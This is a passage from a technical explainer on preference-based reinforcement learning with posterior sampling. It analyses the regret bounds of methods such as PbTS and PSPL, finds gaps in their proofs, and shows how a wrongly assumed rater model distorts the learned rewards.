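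For the robot, the answers depend on the difference in reward between the two routes, a, and the difference between the two endings, c, both of which lie between −1 and 1. The three possible comparisons have utility differences a, c and c − a. Dividing the ranges of a and c into intervals of width ω/2 gives 16/ω² brackets. With the Bradley-Terry link, the theorem uses ω = 2/K, so 4K² brackets are enough. The logarithm of this number is about 15 for a thousand episodes and 29 for a million.

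The eluder dimension measures how many comparisons in a sequence can still be surprising given the earlier ones. For a threshold ε, a comparison is independent of earlier ones if two candidates disagree by more than ε on it, even though their disagreements on the earlier ones add up to at most ε. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every comparison is independent of all those before it, for some threshold no smaller than a chosen minimum.

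Suppose the robot's first two comparisons concern a and c. If two candidates' values for a and c differ by a total of at most ε, their values for c − a also differ by at most ε. The third comparison, which concerns c − a, therefore never adds to the dimension, which is 2.

An older definition adds up squared disagreements and requires the sum to be at most ε². Two candidates may then disagree by 0.7ε about a and by 0.7ε in the opposite direction about c. Their squared disagreements sum to 0.98ε², which meets the condition, but they disagree by 1.4ε about c − a. The dimension is 3 under this definition. The newer definition never gives a larger dimension, and Wu and Sun use it for their regret bound.

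A class can have a large eluder dimension even when the logarithm of its bracketing number is small. Suppose exactly one of a million actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The class then contains a million candidate reward functions, so the logarithm of its bracketing number is at most 14. But comparing two poor actions rules out almost none of them, so the eluder dimension is close to a million.

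Both measures must apply to the class of reward differences, whose functions take two trajectories and return the difference in their utility. The robot has four unknown rewards, but comparisons depend only on a and c, so no number of answers is enough to estimate all four accurately. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) makes the same point for rewards that depend on whole trajectories, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues also measure complexity on reward differences.

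### The regret bound

Let D be the eluder dimension and N the bracketing number, with subscript P for the dynamics and R for reward differences. The theorem bounds the Bayesian regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, by order

εK + H² · D_P · √(K log N_P) + κ · D_R · √(K log N_R).

Here ε is the threshold for asking a question. The factor κ comes from converting errors in predicted answers into errors in utility. Wu and Sun do this conversion correctly here, but not in their proof for PR-LSVI.

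A different general-purpose definition of the eluder dimension would not remove this factor. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a lower bound by Bakhtiari and colleagues showing that a global eluder dimension, one that covers the whole range of the link function, necessarily introduces κ. GINOP avoids this in its leading term by using a "locally sensitive" dimension, which depends on the link function's slope at the true reward differences. The proof for PbTS does not use such a dimension.

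For the robot, suppose p is the only unknown in the dynamics, so D_P = 1. With a million episodes, constants set to 1 and ε = 0, the dynamics term is about 16,000 and the reward term about 103,000. The bound is informative because their sum is well below the trivial limit of 4 million, the most the two policies could lose. Under these assumptions, the bound falls below the trivial limit after about 400 episodes. But with the proof's large constants and the omitted logarithms included, the reward term alone exceeds the trivial limit until more than ten billion episodes have passed.

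The general bound is also looser in ordinary tabular problems. If every state-action pair has its own unknown transition probabilities, D_P is SA and log N_P is about S²A, so the dynamics term is of order H²S²A^(3/2)√K. Goo and Hong's bound for PSRL is H√(SAK). In RiverSwim, the dynamics term for PbTS is about 1,500 times as large as the PSRL bound.

The theorem also restricts the dynamics, because it uses brackets of width 1/(HK|S|), where |S| is the number of states. With infinitely many states, this width is zero, and most infinite classes of dynamics have an infinite bracketing number. The theorem can still apply to a finite list of candidate dynamics, since the bracketing number is then at most the length of the list.

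### A gap in the argument for skipping questions

The term εK is supposed to account for the questions the learner skips. The rule uses independent draws from the reward posterior, but the learner ran π because it was optimal under r′, so r′ is not independent of the trajectories.

Consider a one-step task with 1,000 actions, each independently worth 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. For any two actions, the difference in reward varies by about 0.04 on average between independently drawn reward functions. If ε = 0.05, this is too small for the learner to ever ask a question. But almost every drawn reward function makes some action worth 1, so the learner keeps choosing such an action and expecting a reward of 1, while its average reward is 0.01. Each policy loses about 0.99 per episode, but the proof allows only 0.05.

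The corresponding term for PR-LSVI is larger by a factor of √d, which allows for the learner selecting trajectories whose value its sample overestimates. PbTS needs a comparable correction that depends on the reward class. Setting ε = 0 avoids the problem because the learner then requests a preference whenever its samples disagree at all, but this may require a query in nearly every episode.

The bound on the number of questions does not rely on the faulty step. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is the smaller of

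κ² · D₂ · log N_R / ε² and κ · D_R · √(K log N_R) / ε,

where D₂ is the eluder dimension based on squared disagreements. With a million episodes and ε = K^(−1/4), the second bound is lower only if D₂ is more than about 32 times D_R, leaving out κ and log N_R. What remains unproven is that the learner can save these questions at a cost of only εK in regret.

### What remains expensive

Most of the computation goes into updating the posteriors and sampling from them. With a finite list of candidate reward functions, the learner can update every weight after each answer, but a useful list for a large problem may be far too long for this. With neural networks, exact posterior sampling is infeasible. Wu and Sun point to bootstrapping, which trains several models on resampled data and picks one at random. Bootstrapping has worked well on standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, but their theorem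 assumes exact sampling, and they report no experiments with PbTS.

If the reward depends on the whole trajectory instead of being a sum over steps, the regret proof hardly changes, because it already works with the utilities of whole trajectories. Planning becomes a problem, though, because value iteration doesn't account for how the learner reached a state. For instance, if the person penalises the robot for hitting mud twice, the best action depends on whether it has hit mud before. Adding one bit to the state is enough here, but in general the policy may need a separate action for every possible history, and RiverSwim has up to 12^50, or about 10^54, sequences of states and actions. Wu and Sun present PbTS with additive rewards because nobody knows how to plan efficiently for general trajectory rewards, even in tabular MDPs.

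### Drawing action values directly

A model-free version of Thompson sampling would avoid planning by keeping a posterior over action-value functions. Such a function f gives the utility still to come for every step, state and action if the learner acts optimally afterwards. The learner draws one f, takes the action with the highest value in each state, and compares the resulting run with one from its previous policy.

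The natural way to analyse this method is through the Bellman error, which measures how far f is from being consistent with the true rewards and dynamics:

f_h(s, a) − r(s, a) − the expected value of max f_{h+1} at the next state.

By the posterior-sampling identity, the expected loss of the drawn policy equals the expected sum of the drawn function's Bellman errors. The Bellman eluder dimension, d, measures how often these errors can be large on a new episode despite being small on past ones. If the squared Bellman errors of each drawn function on past episodes add up to at most β, regret is at most of order H√(dKβ). This is the usual √K rate, up to logarithmic factors, if β grows only logarithmically in K.

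The class must satisfy realizability, meaning that it contains the true action-value function, and also completeness, meaning that for every candidate at step h + 1, the class at step h contains the reward plus the expected best value under that candidate. Suppose the robot's true p is 0.9 and the designer adds a candidate under which the clear path is worth 0.5 instead of 1. The first-step class must then contain a function that gives 0.6 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 1.05 for the short route and 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for the long one. Since the rewards and dynamics are unknown, a generalized version of completeness must hold for every combination of them that the learner considers possible. Adding candidates can therefore break completeness, although it never breaks realizability. The designer can add the missing functions, but the regret bound then depends on the larger class. Completing a short list of functions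 may make it very long, though a linear class may stay linear.

It is harder to show that comparisons keep β small. To calculate how likely an answer is under f, the learner must work out which rewards f implies, and this requires the transition probabilities. Suppose f values the short route at 1.5, the clear path at 1 and mud at 0, and the short route leads to the clear path with probability p and to mud otherwise. The implied reward for choosing the short route is then 1.5 − p, which is 0.6 if p = 0.9 and 1.0 if p = 0.5. If the long route's reward is 0.2, the same f predicts that the person prefers short-then-clear to long-then-clear 60% of the time when p = 0.9 and 69% when p = 0.5. The method is therefore model-free only if the dynamics are already known. If the learner substitutes observed transition frequencies, it has built a tabular dynamics model, and the regret bound must include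 that model's errors.

Even when the dynamics are known, trajectory comparisons don't determine the overall reward level. In the task with one state, two actions and H = 2, suppose the prior adds an unknown constant, uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5, to every reward. In every episode, the drawn constant will differ from the true one by 1/6 on average, which produces a Bellman error of that size at each step. Over 1,000 episodes, the absolute errors add up to about 333, even if every policy is optimal. β would then grow in proportion to K, making the bound useless. Fixing the reward level in advance would solve this problem, but comparisons would still give information about differences between whole trajectories, not the Bellman error at each step. The √K rate needs a proof that works with those differences, as the one for PbTS does.

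Such a bound would also depend on κ, since β is of order κ² times the logarithm of the bracketing number. The convenient value κ = 2 is impossible for the Bradley-Terry model, because its κ is always at least 4. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, replacing 2 with the model's actual κ multiplies the bound by about 5 at H = 2 and by about 11,000 at H = 10.

### Gaussian-process models and the results of 2026

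Gaussian processes can handle continuous states, and posterior sampling with them already has regret guarantees when rewards are numerical. *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives a regret bound of order √(KHΓ), ignoring logarithmic factors. Γ is the maximum information gain, the most information that KH noisy measurements can provide about the unknown functions, and it plays a similar role to the eluder dimension. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves sublinear regret when the state space is unbounded, a case that the bracketing argument for PbTS cannot handle in general.

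The recent methods that learn from comparisons explore in other ways. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses optimism. Its planner scores imagined trajectories by predicted reward plus bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the long-term value. In ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 to 10,000 simulated answers per task, UBP2 averaged a 76.1% success rate over the course of training. The same system without optimism averaged 62.6%, and two model-free methods averaged about 61%. The reward bonus contributed little, as the average was still 75.5% when only that bonus was removed. UBP2 uses ensembles of neural networks, so planning with one randomly chosen member would approximate PbTS, but the experiments do not include this comparison.

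The regret bound for UBP2 is of order H³√K(Γ_d^(3/2) + Γ_r^(3/2)), plus errors in the value function, where Γ_d and Γ_r are the information gains for the dynamics and the reward. κ does not appear because the theorem assumes a Gaussian-process reward model whose error bars are already reliable. The standard formulas for such a model require noisy measurements of the reward, which a learner that sees only comparisons does not have. Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem could make the role of preference learning more explicit, and that neural-network ensembles may not be as well calibrated as the theory requires.

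PROSTO, the algorithm of Pavlovic and colleagues, is the closest to PbTS among the 2026 results. It learns from comparisons alone, with unknown dynamics, and explores by adding a random draw from a Gaussian process to its estimates. It extends the approach of PR-LSVI from linear features to kernels, which measure how similar two state-action pairs are. Its running time is polynomial in K. Its worst-case regret bound holds with high probability and is sublinear for every kernel in the Matérn family, a standard family with adjustable smoothness ν. The next table shows how the bounds grow for ν = 5/2, ignoring logarithmic factors and, for UBP2, errors in the value function.

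| Dimension of states and actions | PROSTO | UBP2 | Increase in episodes that halves PROSTO's bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K^0.70 | K^0.75 | 10 times |
| 2 | K^0.80 | K^0.93 | 33 times |
| 5 | K^0.92 | K^1.25 | 4,096 times |

With a √K bound, halving the average regret would take only four times as many episodes. In five dimensions, the UBP2 bound grows faster than K, so it guarantees nothing. The PROSTO bound still implies eventual convergence, but far too slowly for a designer to use it to decide how many comparisons to collect.

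## Starting from offline comparisons by an imperfect rater

The algorithms described so far start without any comparisons, and every poor trajectory they run adds to their regret. But designers often already have some old comparisons, can collect some new ones, and care only about the policy they deploy at the end. Agnihotri, Jain, Ramachandran and Wen study this case in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, published at AISTATS in May 2026. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), uses N offline comparisons to form a prior and then collects one new comparison in each of K online episodes.

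Their main motivation is fine-tuning generative models, such as multi-turn chatbots. Developers often have plenty of preference data from earlier users, but models trained on it tend to do worse in situations it does not cover. A limited number of well-chosen new comparisons could cover those situations. If developers collect these in a trial before release, only the final policy affects later users, so simple regret is the natural measure.

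### Decisiveness and knowledge

Old comparisons may come from someone who judges badly, and Agnihotri and colleagues describe the rater's competence with two numbers. (Their β and λ are unrelated to the widening factor and the ridge penalty in DPS.) Let r be the vector of true rewards. The rater does not know r and judges by her own version of it, r̃, which is a single draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean r and standard deviation 1/λ in every coefficient. If x is the first trajectory's features minus the second's, she prefers the first with probability

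1 / (1 + e^(−β r̃·x)).

β measures how decisive she is. If she values short-then-clear 0.4 more than long-then-clear, she picks it 50% of the time when β = 0, 60% when β = 1 and 98% when β = 10. λ measures how much she knows. As λ grows, r̃ approaches r. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that λ could also describe how closely one user's values match those of the wider population.

A low β produces random errors that average out over many answers, but a low λ produces a consistent error because the rater uses the same r̃ every time.

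### One run of PSPL

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Update a Gaussian prior over the rewards on the N offline answers, and a Dirichlet prior over the dynamics on the transitions in the offline trajectories.
2. Draw a set of rewards and dynamics from the posteriors, then draw a second set.
3. Compute the optimal policy for each set, run both policies, and ask the rater to compare the trajectories.
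4. Update both posteriors and return to step 2, until K episodes have passed.
5. Draw one last set of rewards and dynamics and return the policy that is optimal for it.

The formula for the reward prior in step 1 also includes the probability of the offline trajectories themselves given the reward, because an expert's behaviour is evidence of what is valuable. Using this term requires a model of how the expert chose her actions, which Agnihotri and colleagues do not specify. Their practical version leaves the term out.

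Step 2 is inspired by Top-Two Thompson Sampling, a bandit algorithm that keeps redrawing until the second draw favours a different option from the first. PSPL redraws only until the sampled rewards and dynamics differ. Both come from continuous distributions, so this happens on the first try, but the two policies can still be the same. In the earlier task with one state and two actions, two draws disagreed only 11% of the time after ten answers, so most further comparisons would have been uninformative. Redrawing until the policies differ would avoid this, and the extra exploration would carry no penalty because online losses do not count. As written, PSPL explores the same way as DPS, with a different reward model and a better-informed prior.

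Step 5 also adds unnecessary randomness. If the posterior gives one action a 90% chance of being best, a random draw still returns another action 10% of the time, and the learner has no later episodes where it could use what it learns from trying that action. Returning the policy with the highest expected utility under the posterior never gives higher Bayesian simple regret than returning a randomly drawn one.

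### The bound and its assumptions

For a dataset of fixed size, the theorem bounds Bayesian simple regret by order √(S²AH³/K), ignoring logarithmic factors. The full bound multiplies this by √q, where q is supposed to limit the chance that a policy estimated from the offline data alone is not optimal:

q = 2·exp(−N(1 + γ)²) + exp(−N(1 − γ)³/4).

Here γ is meant to limit the chance that the rater picks the worse trajectory. If γ is 0.1, a thousand offline comparisons shrink the bound by a factor of nearly 10^40. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that regret vanishes exponentially fast as the dataset grows and the rater becomes an expert.

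The proof starts from the posterior-sampling identity, which replaces the final policy's loss with the gap between its value in the drawn model and its true value. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds the expected loss by the square root of the product of two factors, the probability that the final policy is suboptimal and the average squared gap. New data cannot raise the first factor on average, so its value before the online phase, which is at most q, bounds it. The 1/K comes from the second factor.

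The theorem also needs two reachability assumptions. For every state and every step, some policy must have a positive chance of being in that state at that step, and the optimal policy must visit every reachable state with positive probability. The delivery robot's task violates the first assumption if it is read literally, because no policy can start on the clear path. Neither probability appears in the bound, so the guarantee is the same whether a policy can reach a crucial state in half of all episodes or in one out of a billion.

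The bound also doesn't depend on what the offline trajectories contain. Suppose a task has three actions and all N comparisons are between actions 2 and 3. Even a perfect rater then reveals nothing about action 1, yet the bound goes to zero as N grows, with only one online episode. The theorem has no term for the chance that the best action is missing from the data, although the appendix's separate analysis of bandits includes one.

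### More answers from the same rater

The rater's knowledge limits what the learner can learn from her, however many comparisons she answers. Suppose two actions differ in a single feature whose true coefficient is 0.1, so the action with the feature is better by 0.1. With λ = 5, the rater's estimate of this coefficient has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2, so there is a 31% chance that it is negative and she believes the worse action is better. If her estimate is −0.1 and β = 10, she picks the worse action 73% of the time, and more answers would only make the learner surer of what she believes.

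| λ | Standard deviation of the rater's error | Chance that a true coefficient of 0.1 has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 46% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 16% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.00003% |

A learner that knows λ can account for this by staying uncertain about the true reward, but it still has to choose. Suppose the true coefficient is initially equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1. Even if the learner knows the rater's coefficient exactly, its best choice is to follow that coefficient's sign, which is wrong 31% of the time and gives a simple regret of 0.031. PSPL's final random draw is wrong about 40% of the time, which raises the regret to 0.040. Online comparisons do not help, because the same rater answers them using the same r̃. Yet with β = 10, a thousand offline comparisons and one online episode, the theorem's upper bound on the regret is below 10^−53.

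*Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, uses this rater model in a bandit setting without this limit. Its learner starts from offline preferences but receives numerical rewards online, which can reveal that the rater was wrong. PSPL has no second source of information about the true reward.

More raters would help if their errors are independent. The average of 25 raters with λ = 5 has a standard deviation of 0.04, which cuts the chance of a wrong sign to 0.6%. Averaging would not remove a bias that all the raters share. Agnihotri and colleagues note that their practical algorithm extends to several raters with different levels of competence.

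Even a rater with perfect knowledge may not be enough. Infinite β, the ideal case in the theorem, describes a rater who answers without noise, like the person in the delivery example whose answers cannot determine which route is better.

### Where the proof loses the true reward

A step in the appendix hides this limit. Lemma 4.3 defines an error as picking the trajectory that is worse by the rater's own scores, so a rater who consistently follows a wrong reward makes no errors. To connect the rater's scores with the true reward, the proof writes r̃ as r plus a deviation. It then assumes that the true utility of the trajectory the rater scores higher exceeds that of the other by at least Δ, the smallest true gap in the dataset. The stated assumption guarantees only that the two utilities differ by at least Δ, in either direction. When the rater ranks the pair wrongly, the trajectory she scores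 higher is worse by at least Δ, so the proof leaves out the case that matters.

The next line also reverses a sign. Let d be the number of features and B a limit on the sum of the absolute values of a trajectory's features. The lemma gives

γ = exp(−βBt − βΔ) + 1/N, where t = √(2 log(2N√d)) / λ.

Here t is a limit on the rater's error in any coefficient, which she exceeds with probability at most 1/N. The printed formula has −βBt, but the algebra leads to +βBt. With the minus sign, the formula gives a lower error rate to a rater who knows less. The next table applies the formula to the robot's choice between short-then-clear and long-then-clear, with β = 10, N = 1,000, B = 2 and d = 4. The second column gives the actual chance, averaged over raters, of picking the trajectory with lower true utility.

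| λ | Actual chance of a wrong answer | γ as printed | γ with the sign corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 0.10% | Above 100% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 0.46% | 9.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The corrected γ is a valid bound on errors about the true utility of this pair, but it loosens as the dataset grows because t increases with N. At λ = 50, it rises from 9.4% with a thousand comparisons to 17% with a million.

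A third problem would remain even with a correct γ. The proof gets its exponential decrease in N by treating the N answers as independent, each with chance γ of being wrong. Consider a very decisive rater in the example with a coefficient of 0.1 and λ = 5. If she drew a new r̃ for every comparison, 31% of her answers would be wrong, and the majority of a thousand answers would almost certainly be right. Because she draws r̃ only once, her answers are not independent, and there is a 31% chance that nearly all of them are wrong.

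The offline policy in the proof also has a flaw. In each state and at each step, it picks the action with the most appearances in winning trajectories minus appearances in losing ones. This action may not have the highest expected utility. In the earlier example with utilities ten times as large, the long route was optimal but won only 46% of comparisons with the short one. Adding more such comparisons makes the policy more likely to choose the short route. PSPL never uses this policy, so the flaw affects only the guarantee.

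The dependence on K is also unproven. The proof's bound on the gap between drawn and true values includes errors in the transition probabilities but omits errors in the rewards, which are all the learner has to learn in a one-step task. For example, two actions might differ in reward by 0.1, with either possibly the better one. The lemma allows a rater with λ = 100 and β = 0.001, who picks the better action about 50.0025% of the time. The learner would need hundreds of millions of her answers to distinguish them from coin tosses. After 100,000 offline and a million online comparisons, it still picks the wrong action nearly half the time and loses almost 0.05 on average. This is above the theorem's limit, which is about 0.009 when the failure probability δ₁ is 0.1.

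The information-ratio argument for DPS gives a sounder account of what offline data can contribute, though in the narrower case where the dynamics are known, the link is linear, the draws are exact, and regret is measured by the rater's own reward. The DPS bound then depends on the entropy of the optimal policy under the prior. Offline comparisons reduce this entropy on average, by an amount that depends on which trajectories they compare. If they cut it to a quarter, a learner that returns one of its online policies at random needs only a quarter as many online episodes for the same guarantee.

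### Random weights in place of posterior draws

The exact reward posterior has no closed form, because the answers follow a logistic curve and the learner must infer both r and r̃. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore use a form of bootstrapping. They start with a loss function that is minimized by the most probable combination of true rewards, rater's rewards and dynamics. The loss has one term for the online data, one for the offline answers, and one for the prior. The prior term includes a penalty of λ²/2 times the squared distance between r and r̃, which keeps the two closer together when the rater knows more.

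To produce one approximate draw, the learner does the following:

1. Keep each online comparison with probability 0.75 and drop it otherwise.
2. Keep each offline comparison with probability 0.6.
3. Shift the prior terms by random amounts drawn from the prior and from the distribution of the rater's error.
4. Minimise the resulting loss.

The learner repeats this with fresh random choices to get the second draw, and plans separately for each draw. The two results are similar when the comparisons strongly constrain the rewards, but can differ when the evidence is limited or conflicting. The final policy comes from one more draw of the same kind.

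These draws are probably too narrow. With plentiful data, keeping each comparison with probability w gives the estimate a variance of (1 − w)/w times its sampling variance. This factor is 1 for w = 1/2, 2/3 for w = 0.6 and 1/3 for w = 0.75. The learner therefore explores less than it would with exact posterior draws. Agnihotri and colleagues chose the two probabilities because they performed best. Their theorem does not cover this version because it assumes exact draws.

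The printed formula for the shifted prior also omits the factor λ². Without this factor, if the prior variance is 1, each reward draw would be roughly the average of the rater's estimated rewards and a fresh sample from the prior, no matter how much data the learner had. The experiments presumably included the factor.

The designer must supply β and λ. The appendix suggests estimating β by maximum likelihood or setting it to a tuned constant divided by the entropy of the actions in the dataset. The second method assumes that an indecisive rater leaves more uniform action counts. The likelihood depends only on the product of β and r̃, so maximum likelihood also needs an assumption about the scale of the rewards. The appendix acknowledges that λ cannot really be estimated in a single environment because the data contain only one pair of true and rater rewards, a limit that also keeps regret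 from vanishing.

### The experiments

Agnihotri and colleagues tested the bootstrapped version of PSPL in RiverSwim and Mountain Car against DPS and LPbRL, the optimistic algorithm from *Dueling RL*. They gave PSPL a thousand offline comparisons from a simulated rater with λ = 50 and β = 10, and ran it five times. PSPL had lower simple and cumulative regret than both other algorithms.

Comparing PSPL with LPbRL reveals little about how well the algorithms explore, because LPbRL has no way to use offline data and started without any. DPS is the fairer baseline, since the researchers initialised its reward and dynamics models on the same dataset. PSPL and DPS explore in nearly the same way, so PSPL's advantage probably comes from its reward model, which matches the simulated rater, or from the bootstrapped draws. The results also come from only five runs, compared with 100 per algorithm in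 the original DPS experiments.

The researchers then varied the dataset and the rater, and regret fell substantially as N, β or λ increased. More data helped even with a "mediocre" rater (β = 5), though such a rater is still quite decisive and picks a trajectory she values 1 higher more than 99% of the time. Regret may also have a permanent lower limit at a fixed λ even though more data helps, because it can fall a long way before reaching that limit. The limit would be hard to see at λ = 50, the value in the main comparison, because the rater's coefficients are off by only about 0.02.

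Three tests in the appendix gave PSPL a wrong model of the rater:

| What was wrong | The simulated rater | Result |
|---|---|---|
| λ | True λ = 1,000, while PSPL assumed other values | Worse as the error grew, still ahead of the baselines |
| β | True β = 10, while PSPL assumed other values | Worse as the error grew, still ahead of the baselines |
| The way she answers | Always picks her favourite, with λ = 10 or 1,000 | Well ahead of the baselines |

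The test of λ covers the safer mistake, which is to assume too low a value. A rater with λ = 1,000 is almost perfectly informed, so a learner that assumes less is too cautious. Assuming λ = 1,000 when the true value is 5 would be dangerous, because the learner would trust the rater's errors. A wrong β distorts the learner's confidence but is less serious in principle, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The third test replaces the logistic curve with a noiseless link, and at λ = 10 it also includes a noticeable error in what the rater values.

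The last experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between two images generated from the same text prompt, covering about 35,000 distinct prompts. The image generator starts from random noise and removes it gradually, so the researchers treated the 50 denoising steps as a trajectory. They used 50,000 human preferences for the prior and ran 100,000 online episodes for each cluster of similar prompts, with images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. They compared PSPL only with DPS, because the set of models that LPbRL must search grows exponentially. PSPL's sample images scored higher than DPS's over five runs, and PSPL took 3.7 hours to train, compared with 3.5 for DPS.

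In this experiment, people supplied only the offline preferences. A weighted combination of two automatic image-quality models determined the online preferences, always in favor of the higher-scoring image, and was also used to score the final images. The result therefore shows that PSPL raises this score more than DPS does, but the score may differ from what people prefer. The experiment also departs from the model behind PSPL, in which one rater with one version of the reward provides both the offline and the online preferences.

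The reward model was also very simple. It was a weighted sum of three features at each step: how well the final image matched the prompt, the size of the predicted noise, and the fraction of steps completed. The last feature has the same total for every trajectory, so it cancels in every comparison, and the preferences could determine only the weights on matching the prompt and on the total amount of noise.

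## A wrong model of how people choose

If the true rewards and dynamics lie in the learner's model class and only its model of how the rater chooses is wrong, how much this error increases regret depends largely on whether outcomes are random.

### When only the order matters

In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, each policy produces a single trajectory. The best policy is the one whose trajectory has the highest utility, so only the order of the utilities matters. A single rater with any strictly increasing link picks the better of two trajectories more than half the time. If the learner compares every pair equally often, a linear fit and a Bradley-Terry fit both rank trajectories by total wins. With enough answers, that ranking is right even if the assumed link is wrong.

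A linear model fit to a logistic rater's choices can rank trajectories wrongly when some pairs are never compared. For example, suppose four trajectories are worth 0, 5, 10 and 20, and the rater has compared only 5 with 0, 10 with 5, and 20 with 0. The better trajectory wins almost every time, so the linear fit treats all three gaps as about equal. Its estimates are 0, 0.49, 0.99 and 0.50, which put the trajectory worth 10 above the one worth 20. Comparing those two directly, as often as each of the other pairs, corrects the order.

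### When the size of the gaps matters

With random outcomes, the learner has to weigh good trajectories against bad ones, and the order alone no longer settles which policy is best. Let trajectories A, B and C have utilities 0, 2 and 8. A logistic rater prefers B to A 88.1% of the time, C to B 99.8% and C to A almost always. The learner uses the regression from DPS, which assumes a linear link, on a large and equal number of answers for each pair. With A fixed at 0, it chooses b and c to minimise

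(b − 0.381)² + (c − b − 0.498)² + (c − 0.500)²,

where each number is a share of wins minus 1/2. The solution is b = 0.25 and c = 0.63. The order is right, but the gap between B and C is really three times the gap between A and B, and the fit makes it only about 1.5 times as large.

Suppose one policy always produces B, while another produces C with probability 0.3 and A otherwise. The second policy has an expected value of 0.3 · 8 = 2.4, against 2 for the first. In the fitted model, its expected value is only 0.3 · 0.63 = 0.19, against 0.25 for the first, so the learner prefers the first. If the learner settles on that policy for both trajectories in each episode, it loses 0.4 on each, and total regret reaches 800 after a thousand episodes.

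More answers won't correct the error. Comparing B with itself is uninformative, and when one policy tries the gamble, B wins 62% of the time because the gamble usually ends in A. A model fitted to those comparisons alone therefore still favours B.

The mix of comparisons affects the result as much as the link does. The gamble is truly better whenever its chance of producing C is above 25%. The next table shows the fitted model's threshold.

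| Comparisons in the data | Estimate for B | Estimate for C | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of all three | 0.25 | 0.63 | 41% |
| Only A–B and B–C | 0.38 | 0.88 | 43% |
| Only A–B and A–C | 0.38 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Only B–C and A–C | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.4% |
| 10% A–B, 45% each of the others | 0.12 | 0.56 | 21% |

With the correct link, every row would give 25% once there were enough answers. A designer can therefore test the link by refitting the model on different subsets of the data and checking whether the estimates change.

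The fitting method matters too. An exact Bayesian update under the linear link, restricted to rewards that give valid probabilities, puts B at 0.12 and C at 0.50 on the equal mix, which favors the gamble. This is luck, because on the comparisons that arise from running B against the gamble, the same update puts B at 0.28 and again favors B.

The regret proof for DPS fails here because it assumes a linear link. Wu and Sun's bounds allow other links, but the learner must know which one applies. In PbTS, a wrong link also breaks the posterior-sampling identity, since the learner's posterior is no longer the distribution of the true reward given the history. Novoseller and colleagues found that DPS performed well with simulated logistic raters, but they did not design their environments to make the best policy depend on the exact size of a gap.

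### Learning without a known link

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) does not assume a particular link. Its algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and runs both versions. Raters compare the two sets of runs, and a majority vote determines whether the parameters move in the direction of the change or the opposite way. The algorithm uses only which version is better, not by how much. The link must still be increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope at zero.

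A majority vote on single runs would still choose B over the gamble. Zhang and Ying therefore have raters compare the average return of a batch of runs from each policy. In the example above, the gamble wins 38% of comparisons between single runs, 52% between averages of two runs and 55% between averages of four. This is harder for raters, and Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not average a large batch accurately.

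The algorithm provably approaches a stationary policy, meaning one that small changes to the parameters no longer improve. That policy may not be the best one, and the theorem does not bound regret. The algorithm also keeps no posterior, so it is an alternative to posterior sampling rather than a fix for it.

In experiments with two simulated robots, Zhang and Ying compared Sign-SZPO with ZPG, their earlier method, which assumes a logistic link. The table shows the average return of the final policy over 50 random seeds.

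| Robot | Simulated raters | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Logistic | 1,734 | 1,589 |
| HalfCheetah | Linear | 1,346 | 1,542 |
| Hopper | Logistic | 3,079 | 3,055 |
| Hopper | Linear | 2,831 | 3,006 |

The method that doesn't know the link performed nearly as well as ZPG when ZPG assumed the right link, and better when ZPG assumed the wrong one. But these robots move almost deterministically, so the runs barely test the problem with gambles. In a small grid world with random moves, ZPG with the wrong link learned more slowly but ended with a similar return.

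### The wrong temperature

A logistic rater may be more or less decisive than the learner assumes. Like a wrong β in PSPL, this mismatch only rescales the estimated rewards, so the best policy stays the same. The posterior is correct for the rescaled rewards if the prior was.

A limit on the rewards can make this harmless error harmful. Suppose the learner correctly limits utilities to between 0 and 8, but the rater is twice as decisive as it assumes. Her answers fit utilities of 0, 4 and 16. The limit holds C at 8, and with equal numbers of comparisons the best remaining fit puts B at 3.5. The learner then values the gamble at 2.4 and chooses B instead. Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI uses a limit of this kind, a bound on the reward vector. Setting a generous limit on the rescaled rewards fixes the problem but weakens the regret bound.

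A temperature that varies between comparisons is a more serious problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models a rater with limited attention, who may answer almost at random either because two options are equally good or because an important difference is hard to notice. A Bradley-Terry fit treats both cases as a small gap in reward.

Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, with numbers that follow the pattern of Xing's main example. The best option wins only 55% of its comparisons with each of the others, because its advantages are hard to see. The middle option is visibly better than the worst and wins 73% of their comparisons. The better option therefore wins a majority in every pair. But with 100 comparisons per pair, the middle option has 118 wins and the best has 110, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the middle option first. Outcomes here are deterministic, but that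 doesn't prevent this error, because a single link no longer applies to all the comparisons.

This violates the assumption in both DPS and PbTS that answers depend only on the difference in utility. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot correct the problem, because many incompatible reward vectors fit the same answer probabilities. Extra measurements can help. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons, response times gave information about the size of the gap that single answers did not.

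### Raters who disagree

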